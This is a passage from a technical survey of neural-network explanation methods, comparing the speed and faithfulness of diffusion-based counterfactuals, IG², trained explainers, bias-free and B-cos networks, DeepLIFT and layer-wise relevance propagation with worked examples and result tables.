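clean estimate = (noisy image − √(1 − ᾱ) × ε) / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ is the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains at that level. The same generator call also provides the next denoising step, so 60 levels take about 60 calls instead of 1,830. The measured speed-up was smaller than the 30-fold drop in calls, presumably because the amount of classifier computation stayed the same. The time for 1,000 portraits fell to 36 minutes, or to 46 minutes (2.8 seconds per image) with a mask that confines the changes to a small region.

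The same timing test shows how much time and memory a backward pass through the generator takes. GMD, a related method, also uses the one-step estimate but sends the classifier's gradient back through the generator instead of approximating it. It took 1 hour and 46 minutes, about three times as long as FastDiME without its mask, and used 2.6 times as much memory.

It is less clear whether the shortcut reduces quality. On the smile task, FastDiME flipped 99.0% of predictions and DiME 97.2%, but FastDiME's images were less realistic. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, was 4.18 against DiME's 3.17 (lower is better). Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, found a much larger loss when they added the one-step estimate alone to DiME. The distance rose to 95.76 and only 55.2% of predictions flipped.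 Strengthening the gradient eightfold raised the flips to 100%, and confining the edits to the pixels with the largest classifier gradients reduced the distance to 0.71. Their method, MaskDiME, is more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, partly because it needs fewer repeat attempts.

The fastest of these methods is FiRe, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report to be about three times as fast as MaskDiME. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image once, then alters the noisy image at most 15 times at that noise level. Each time, a generator trained to produce a clean image in one call removes the noise so that the classifier can evaluate the result, and FiRe stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each.

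Counting the two networks separately explains the difference. The counts below follow from the published settings and are for a single attempt:

| Method | Classifier steps | Generator, forward | Generator, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur mask | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| DiME | 60 | 1,830 | 0 |
| DVCE | 100, plus 100 in the second classifier | 100 | 300 |
| FastDiME | 60 | about 60 | 0 |
| FiRe | up to 315 | up to 15 | up to 15 |

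DVCE needs three backward passes per level because its formulas scale or rotate the gradients of the two classifiers and the distance separately. FiRe takes 21 classifier steps per iteration, 20 of them for a SmoothGrad map used to choose where to edit. Multiplying the reported speed-ups makes FiRe roughly ninety times as fast as DiME, even though it can use five times as many classifier steps, so nearly all the time saved has come from the generator.

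One iteration is still not enough. A stripped-down version of FiRe with a single guided update flipped only 41.6% of predictions on larger portraits. The full method flipped 92.4% with a limit of 5 updates, 99.1% with 10 and 99.9% with 15.

FiRe's time also excludes training its generator, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors for the small portraits. DiME and MaskDiME can use existing diffusion models. If the training and test processors were comparable, FiRe would have to produce nearly 400,000 explanations before it saved time overall compared with MaskDiME, although one generator can serve any number of classifiers for the same kind of image.

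All these timings are for portraits of 128 × 128 pixels and a yes-or-no attribute, and a speed-up there means little if the method fails on ordinary photographs. In the ImageNet results that Guo and colleagues collected for three pairs of similar animals, DiME flipped no predictions, FastDiME flipped between 14% and 20%, DVCE 58% to 99%, and MaskDiME at least 99.7%.

### Using the optimised image as a baseline (IG²)

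Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use the same kind of optimisation to improve an attribution. Path methods need a baseline and a path, and IG² gets both from one search. It picks a reference image from another class, then changes the original image by gradient descent until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the reference:

minimise over δ: ‖r(x + δ) − r(x_ref)‖²

Here r is the activation of the network's second-to-last layer and δ is the change to the image. IG² uses the final image from the search as the baseline and the images along the way as the path, then scores the pixels as other path methods do.

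Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the larger term, so Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output of 3. The search in IG² first lowers x₁ to 2, where the two terms are equal. From there it must lower both features to reduce the output further, and it ends at (0, 1). x₂ now gets part of the credit, which is reasonable because the output would still be 2 if x₁ were set to 0.

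Each point on the path needs two gradients, one for the search and one for the attribution. Zhuo and Ge also average over about ten references, so IG² takes about 20 times as many gradients as Integrated Gradients. With their 500 steps for ImageNet, that is about 10,000 per image. The references can run in parallel, but the 500 search steps cannot. The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | Seconds per image | Localisation | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
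|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.14 | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Expected Gradients | 8.34 | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| Guided IG | 37.0 | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| IG² | 108.2 | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

IG² clearly leads in localisation and insertion, but in deletion it only equals Expected Gradients, which took a thirteenth of the time. Its advantage also depends on the data. For a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, IG² and Expected Gradients were within 0.002 of each other on both insertion and deletion. On a synthetic benchmark, IG² had a worse infidelity score than plain Integrated Gradients (0.021 against 0.015).

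Zhuo and Ge separated the effects of baseline and path on images of faulty silicon wafers. Replacing the black baseline with the optimised image, while keeping the path straight, raised localisation from 0.732 to 0.845 and insertion from 0.829 to 0.842. Also replacing the straight path with the search path raised them to 0.849 and 0.898. The baseline therefore accounts for almost all the gain in localisation, and the path for most of the gain in insertion. By contrast, the curved path added almost nothing with the generative flow in the previous section.

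IG² is not a substitute for a counterfactual. Its search doesn't limit how far the image may move, and Zhuo and Ge say that the endpoint isn't a counterfactual in the usual sense. They argue that it stays close to real images of the other class. But the search matches the reference only inside the network and uses no generative model, so its objective doesn't prevent adversarial changes to the pixels.

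### Explainers trained in advance

Another way to avoid the loop is to run the slow computation on a set of training examples and train a second model to predict its result. Each new explanation then takes a single pass. FastSHAP, which Zhuo and Ge mention, does this for Shapley values, so the user no longer has to sample many combinations of features.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply the idea to models that reason about an image in text. The slow method hides one region of the image at a time and measures how much less probable the generated words become. Their explainer predicts this drop from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. The explainer is only a weighted sum, with one learned coefficient per attention head, or 1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36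 heads. The model already computes the attention weights as it generates text, so the explainer needs no backward pass and almost no extra computation.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random combinations of hidden regions each, which makes 64,000 masked runs, and took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. On the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the results were:

| Method | Agreement with measured drops | Seconds per ten tokens |
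|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Trained explainer | 0.72 | 0.024 |

AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation, which a later section explains. The trained explainer agrees with the slow method as well as AttnLRP does, in about a hundredth of AttnLRP's time. If the processors are comparable, saving 2.6 seconds for every ten tokens makes up for the training time after about 63,000 tokens, or a few dozen long chains of reasoning. But the agreement is far from perfect, especially as random scores already get 0.31. Each weight also belongs to a particular attention head, so a different model needs a new explainer. Kang and colleagues trained the explainer only on examples that the model had answered correctly, although people most need an explanation when the answer is wrong.

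Training in advance is harder to apply to counterfactuals, because the explainer must produce a whole image. Augustin and colleagues consider an earlier method, which trains an image generator for each classifier, to require too much computation to be practical for explaining several large models. Oueslati and colleagues build a classifier into the diffusion model, and this classifier makes its decisions through concepts that people can recognise and switch on or off. This removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images, but the counterfactuals explain only the built-in classifier, not one that a user already has.

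## Exact answers from one pass in networks without bias terms

Most of the methods so far leave the network unchanged and use extra passes to compute the explanation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, from 2021, proposes removing the network's bias terms so that one backward pass gives the exact Integrated Gradients scores. A layer normally computes Wx + b, where x is its input, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training sets both the weights and the biases. Without the biases, the layer computes only Wx.

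### Why one gradient is enough

Many networks without biases have a property called nonnegative homogeneity:

F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

Let F be the raw score for one class, before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Halving every input value halves F.

With a baseline of zero, the points on the line from baseline to input are αx, for α from 0 to 1. Differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to xᵢ. On the left, the chain rule gives α times the gradient at αx, because a small change in xᵢ changes αxᵢ by α times as much. The right side gives α times the gradient at x. Dividing both by α leaves

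∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) = ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line, except perhaps at zero itself, and a single point doesn't affect the integral. The average gradient along the line equals the gradient at the input, so

IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

This is Input×Gradient. Since F(0) = 0, the scores add up to the whole output F(x).

This works in a ReLU network because, without biases, scaling the input by a positive number scales the value that reaches each ReLU by the same number. No value changes sign, so no gate flips, and the whole line lies on one linear piece of the network. For example, a network without biases can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 3), the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Input×Gradient gives scores of 1 and 0, the same as Integrated Gradients gave earlier.

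The proof also covers functions of degree k ≥ 1, for which F(αx) = αᵏF(x). The gradient at αx is then αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k:

IGᵢ = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

The product x₁x₂ has degree 2. At (0.5, 1), Input×Gradient gives each feature a score of 0.5, so the scores add up to twice the output. Halving them gives the correct 0.25 each.

### Which layers qualify

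A chain of homogeneous layers is homogeneous, so we can check each layer separately. Matrix multiplications and convolutions qualify, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ReLU qualifies because its kink is at zero, as do variants with a different slope on each side of zero. Average pooling qualifies because it is linear, and max pooling qualifies because the largest value in a group is still the largest after scaling.

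A bias breaks the property even in a linear model. If F(x) = ax + b, then F(αx) = αax + b, but αF(x) = αax + αb. In a ReLU network, a bias shifts the threshold at which a unit turns on, so the unit can switch on or off partway along the line from zero to x. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, also adds constants, so the 2021 experiments used a version of ResNet-50 that trains without it.

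Transformers fall outside the theorem even without biases. Attention multiplies pairs of computed quantities and applies a softmax to the products to get its weights. Suppose two products are 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the input makes the products 4 and 0, and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. The network's slope therefore changes along the line. Layer normalisation causes a different problem, because it divides values by their current standard deviation and so cancels any scaling of its input. A network in which F(αx) = F(x) has degree 0, and its Input×Gradient scores add up to zero whatever the output is. (Some of the backward rules in the next section deal with normalisation layers in another way.)

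### Results from 2021

In the 2021 experiments, researchers trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The gap is the average difference between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, as a percentage of the Integrated Gradients score.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap, with biases | Gap, without |
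|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining gaps come from approximating Integrated Gradients with a sum. The gaps in ordinary networks are very large, considering that a map of zeros would have a gap of exactly 100%. However, the measure gives pixels with tiny scores as much weight as important ones.

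*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* describes the loss of accuracy as marginal, which is true for VGG16, but ResNet-50's top-5 error rose by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. The same researchers later reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scored class, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). A ResNet-50 without batch normalisation scored 75.81%, and one that also had no biases scored 73.51%.

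The quality tests from 2021 replace pixels with a blurred version in order of their scores and track either the class score or the accuracy. These are the results for AlexNet without biases, where X-Gradient is the paper's name for Input×Gradient on a homogeneous network:

| Method | Gradients | Class score, keeping the most positive pixels (higher is better) | Class score, keeping the most negative pixels (lower is better) | Accuracy, keeping top pixels (higher is better) | Accuracy, removing top pixels (lower is better) |
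|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| X-Gradient | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random scores | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

The tie between the top two methods only confirms the theorem. The comparison with the other one-gradient methods is more informative, and X-Gradient beats them on three of the four tests. The table doesn't include results for Input×Gradient on the ordinary AlexNet, which would show how much removing the biases improved the one-pass explanation. Integrated Gradients did better on the ordinary AlexNet on all four tests, but Hesse and colleagues warn against comparing different networks this way, because the results also depend on how each network scales its outputs.

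### A correct explanation of a different function

The one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has two biases, both equal to 1. Removing them gives

F(x) = −ReLU(−x)

This function is 0 for every positive input. At input 2, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients both give 0, which matches the output exactly. But the correct score for the original network is still 1.

Retraining can't restore the original function. For positive inputs, a homogeneous network with one input can only compute a multiple of x, so its output can't rise and then level off. With more inputs, the output still changes in proportion to the distance from zero along every line out of zero. The theorem therefore excludes every network that saturates along such a line. The networks it covers can still saturate in other ways. In the min example, x₂ gets a score of 0 at (1, 3), although setting x₂ to 0 would lower the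 output from 1 to 0.

A practical advantage of homogeneity is that lowering an image's contrast doesn't change the order of the class scores, because it multiplies them all by the same number. In the 2021 experiments, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply as the contrast decreased, while the version without biases kept its accuracy. Lower contrast still makes that version's probabilities more even, so its predictions become less confident.

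The one-pass method also requires a zero baseline. Image classifiers usually subtract the average colour from every pixel first, so zero represents that average rather than black, and pixels close to it get almost no credit. With ordinary Integrated Gradients, the user can try a different baseline. Doing so here would again take many passes, unless the user shifts the inputs and trains a new network.

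### Training with attribution priors

One-pass scores matter most in training with attribution priors, the penalties mentioned earlier that steer a network towards sensible attributions. The training objective becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × Ω(attribution)

The penalty Ω might be large, for instance, when the scores fall on the background of a photograph, and λ sets its strength. Each update also has to differentiate the attribution with respect to the weights. According to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, an earlier project that used Integrated Gradients to compute the attribution reported a thirty-fold increase in training time.

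The paper's test used health records from 13,000 people, with 118 yes-or-no attributes each, to predict who would be alive ten years later. The prior encouraged the network to rely on few attributes, which helps when data are scarce. Each of the 200 runs trained on only 100 people. X-Gradient gave better predictions than the other one-gradient methods. Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines at random, needed about 32 samples per update to match X-Gradient. With more than 32 it did slightly better, which the paper attributes to X-Gradient's fixed baseline and the network's lack of bias terms.

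In the ResNet-50 timings given earlier, an update with X-Gradient is about 130 times as fast as one with 32 samples of Expected Gradients. The number of samples accounts for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about four presumably comes from the implementation and the test's small batches of two images.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used a ResNet-50 without biases for the same reason. It penalised scores that fell outside boxes around the objects in photographs. In the best case, this raised the share of positive scores inside the boxes by 7.2 percentage points and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 1.4. More often, better localisation came with lower accuracy. Because each class needs its own backward pass, the method penalised only one randomly chosen class per image.

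The many-step approach is still in use, for example in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which computes ordinary Integrated Gradients during training.

### B-cos networks

A ReLU network without biases computes F(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) is a matrix that depends on which gates are open. This summary is exact, but Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, point out that people find such matrices hard to interpret and that they do poorly in localisation tests. Their solution is to change what each unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by the input x, and the result depends on the lengths of both and on the angle θ between them. A B-cos unit uses weights ŵ of length 1 and multiplies by a further power of the cosine:

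B-cos(x) = (ŵ · x) × |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹

If B = 2 and an input of length 10 is at 60° to the weights, a B-cos unit outputs 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while an ordinary unit with the same weights would output 5. At 0° both output 10. A B-cos unit reaches its maximum only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so training for high class scores turns the weights towards patterns typical of the class.

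To explain an output, one pass holds each cosine factor fixed and multiplies the rescaled weight matrices of all layers together. The result is again a matrix W(x), and feature i contributes xᵢ times the entry of W(x) for that feature and the class. These contributions add up exactly to the output, but they differ from Input×Gradient because the true gradient also includes each feature's effect on the cosine factors.

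The difference can be large. Take a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The B-cos explanation gives 1.8 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Yet setting the second feature to 0 would raise the output to 3, because the input would then line up with the weights. A single B-cos unit is homogeneous, since scaling the input doesn't change the angle, so Integrated Gradients equals Input×Gradient here. Both give about 2.95 and −1.15, and the negative score correctly shows that the second feature lowered the output. B-cos scores therefore sum exactly to the output but can miss a feature's effect.

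Böhle and colleagues also encode each colour value twice, as r and 1 − r, so that black pixels can contribute. The two values always add up to 1, which gives the network a constant again. A ReLU network without biases can then compute r + (1 − r) − ReLU((1 − r) − r), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 2r), the one-input network with x = 2r. No colour is encoded as zero in both channels, which is the baseline.

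On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the original, while the B-cos versions of three other networks were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate than theirs. Longer training eliminated the difference for DenseNet-121. The extra operations made training and inference up to 60% slower. To test localisation, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the image of that class. The B-cos explanations were close to perfect and beat Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods. However, the grids contained only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, which may have made the results look better.

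Hesse and colleagues provide more direct evidence on faithfulness. They first trained the networks further on images with missing patches, so that such images would no longer be unusual inputs. Then they deleted one patch of an image at a time and checked whether patches with higher scores caused larger drops in the output. Networks designed to be explainable, including a B-cos ResNet-50, did better on this test than standard ones. But the B-cos network was also more fragile, with an accuracy of 38% when the most damaging patches were removed, compared with 54% for the standard ResNet-50.

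B-cos networks can include attention, which the homogeneity theorem excludes. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats the attention weights as fixed numbers for a given input, like the cosine factors, and uses normalisation layers that add no biases at inference time. The features' contributions still add up to the output, but they don't include the effect a feature has by changing the attention weights.

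### Converting a pretrained network

Training from scratch is impractical for large models, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing network, sets its biases to zero and B to 2, and trains it further. On ResNet-18, removing the biases was essential for localisation. The converted network scored 47.2% on the grid test with biases and 87.6% without them, at almost the same accuracy (71.5% without biases against 71.2% with them).

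The top-1 accuracies on ImageNet show what conversion gains and loses:

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

On average, converting a network was 5.2 times as fast as training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy. The least encouraging result was for the newer ResNet-50, which had needed longer training to reach its original accuracy and lost 3.6 points of it after conversion. Some of the gains in other networks may come simply from the extra training.

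Others have since extended the approach. *FaCT* (2025) adds bias-free components that trace an image classifier's decisions back to recognisable concepts inside it, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies B-cos layers to graph neural networks.

For language, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two similar models while training them to classify texts. They measured faithfulness by the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, after masking the highest-scored words. The IMDB texts are film reviews, and the AG News texts are news stories:

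| Model and method | Drop, AG News | Drop, IMDB | Seconds per 100 IMDB texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, Input×Gradient | 15.3 | 18.3 | not measured |
| Ordinary BERT, Sequential Integrated Gradients | 27.0 | 29.3 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary BERT, sampled Shapley values | 44.0 | 58.3 | 37.2 |
| B-cos BERT, Input×Gradient | 26.9 | 61.7 | not measured |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 8.9 |
| B-cos BERT, built-in explanation | 64.2 | 75.3 | 0.08 |

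Comparisons within B-cos BERT are the safest, because the size of a drop also depends on how confident a model is. On this model, the built-in explanation beats LIME and takes about a hundredth of the time. It also clearly beats Input×Gradient. Ignoring changes in the angle and in the attention weights therefore seems to help in this test, even though it was misleading in the two-feature example.

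Conversion lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 94.1% to 89.9%, and by only about one percentage point on the other two datasets. Twenty rounds of general training on unlabelled text before the task recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, but that takes far more computation. High values of B also made the model rely more on misleading cues. In a hate-speech dataset, 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" should have been flagged. Ordinary BERT flagged 53%, while the B-cos model flagged 57% at the recommended B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify text, not models that generate it.

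## Changing the backward rules (DeepLIFT and relevance propagation)

Removing the bias terms changes the network so that one gradient gives the right scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead change only the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass multiplies the signal by a derivative at each layer. These methods replace some of those derivatives with factors that take little extra work to compute, so one backward pass is still enough.

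### Slopes between the baseline and the input (DeepLIFT)

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records what each unit receives and returns. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each non-linear unit with the slope between the two runs:

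slope = (change in what the unit returns) / (change in what the unit receives)

Linear layers keep their weights. The signal that arrives at feature i, multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's score.

In the one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1 at the baseline of 0. At the input of 2, it receives −1 and returns 0. The slope is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so the signal at x is also 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The derivative at the input is 0 because the gate is shut there, but the slope covers the whole distance from the baseline, including the part where the gate is open. DeepLIFT also gives each feature of the redundant pair the correct score of ½.

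DeepLIFT also removes the jump at the kink. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, Input×Gradient falls from 0.99 to 0, while DeepLIFT's score rises from 0.99 to 1. If a unit receives almost the same value in both runs, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

DeepLIFT needs one more forward pass than Input×Gradient, to run the network on the baseline, but the result can be reused for every input with the same baseline. If the network contains only linear layers and units with a single input, such as ReLUs, the scores satisfy completeness exactly.

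### Why the slopes do not obey the chain rule

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates their axiom of implementation invariance, because two networks with the same outputs can get different scores. Their example is a pair of networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks return 0, so f and g always have the same output. That output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

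In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and its output goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is ½. The scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. In g, the input to the ReLU around x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its slope is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The scores are 3 × ⅔ = 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

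Multiplying slopes works along a chain of one-input units, because the intermediate changes cancel, but it can fail when a unit combines several inputs. On the straight line from baseline to input, the two gates between x₁ and the output of g are open together only in the second half, so the average derivative is ½. DeepLIFT calculates a slope for each gate separately and multiplies ⅔ by 1, which gives ⅔ instead of ½ because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

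Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because training might produce either version of a function, depending on its random starting point. The scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to the network's behaviour.

### DeepLIFT as a stand-in for Integrated Gradients

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients on classifiers of digits, photographs and film reviews. They set random groups of features to zero, ranging from one feature to about 80% of all features, and correlated each group's total score with the drop in the output. The two methods gave very similar results in most of the tests, especially on simple models, so Ancona and colleagues consider DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients.

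The exception was an LSTM, a type of text network that multiplies signals by one another. They illustrate the problem with

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), DeepLIFT's slopes for the two ReLUs are ½ and 1. Both factors equal 1 at the input, so the derivative of the product with respect to each factor is also 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives 2 × ½ = 1 to the first feature and 1 to the second, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

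Attention multiplies signals too, which limits DeepLIFT's use in language models. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to the language model BERT and notes that the method becomes more complicated there. DeepLIFT is still used for image classifiers. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains these classifiers through concepts, offers it as an alternative to Integrated Gradients that takes less computation.

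Shrikumar and colleagues also developed a second rule, RevealCancel, for features that work together. It splits the change in a unit's input into a positive and a negative part, then averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they could be added. This takes a few more evaluations of the ReLU but no extra pass through the network. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the plain slope rule assigns the whole output to x₁, as Integrated Gradients does, but RevealCancel assigns each feature ½, its Shapley value.

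In one test, a network had to detect whether two short patterns both occurred in an artificial DNA sequence. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the plain slope rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no credit, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. RevealCancel also did best at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. But the digits were a weak test of saturation, because Integrated Gradients did no better than Input×Gradient on them.

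### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output itself instead of the change from a baseline. The share that a unit receives is its relevance. LRP gives the output unit a relevance of f(x), then works backward and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the total stays the same in every layer:

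Σᵢ Rᵢ (input) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (last layer) = f(x)

Many divisions would satisfy this. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of everything unit j receives. A bias counts as an input and takes a share of the relevance, so the features' scores usually don't add up to the output. Non-linear units with one input pass on their relevance unchanged.

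The basic rule breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number with the same sign as zⱼ to the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence. For activations that are never negative, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)) × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.9:

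| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 1 |

The epsilon rule shrinks both scores and loses some relevance, though in practice ε is much smaller. The gamma rule conserves relevance and keeps the scores moderate, but it no longer divides relevance according to the actual contributions.

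LRP's basic rule is still affected by saturation. In the one-input network at x = 2, the ReLU contributes 0 and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so the constant gets all the relevance and x gets none. Input×Gradient gives x the same score, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule equals Input×Gradient in every ReLU network if ε is negligible. This version of LRP is therefore implementation invariant on ReLU networks, although Sundararajan and colleagues criticise both LRP and DeepLIFT for lacking that property. It gives the two inputs scores of 3 and −1 in both f and g above, but these scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

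With other activation functions, LRP and Input×Gradient differ. LRP passes relevance through the activation function unchanged, which amounts to replacing the function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids. Functions that output 0 for an input of 0, including those in most current language models, avoid this problem.

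### Rules for attention, normalisation and gated units

The rules described so far do not suit three operations in transformers. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) handle all three in *AttnLRP*.

Normalisation layers cancel any scaling of their input, so Input×Gradient loses nearly all the relevance there. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the layer's divisor as a constant, so that relevance passes through the division unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this rule.

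Attention multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax to get weights, and uses the weights to average vectors called values. Ali and colleagues also treat these weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. This version, called CP-LRP, shows what information each word passed on, but not why the model attended to that word.

AttnLRP uses both approaches. Wherever the network multiplies two quantities, it assigns half the relevance to each. Input×Gradient would give each the full amount and double the total, the same error DeepLIFT made with multiplied signals. The rule also covers the gated units that many language models use between attention layers, since these units multiply one signal by another.

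For the softmax, AttnLRP uses

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance of that weight. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. When the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.73 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because a softmax returns equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a bias.

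### Running the rules as Input×Gradient

Early software for these rules replaced the backward function of every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that ordinary Input×Gradient gives the same scores if the program treats certain terms as constants. Automatic differentiation software has a command that does this by keeping a term's value but setting its derivative to zero.

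For a product of a and b, the program calculates

½ab + constant(½ab)

The value is still ab, but the derivative is half as large, so each factor gets half the relevance. For a non-linear unit g, the program calculates z × constant(g(z)/z). In a normalisation layer, it holds the divisor constant. CP-LRP also holds the attention weights constant. AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as Input×Gradient, so it needs no change.

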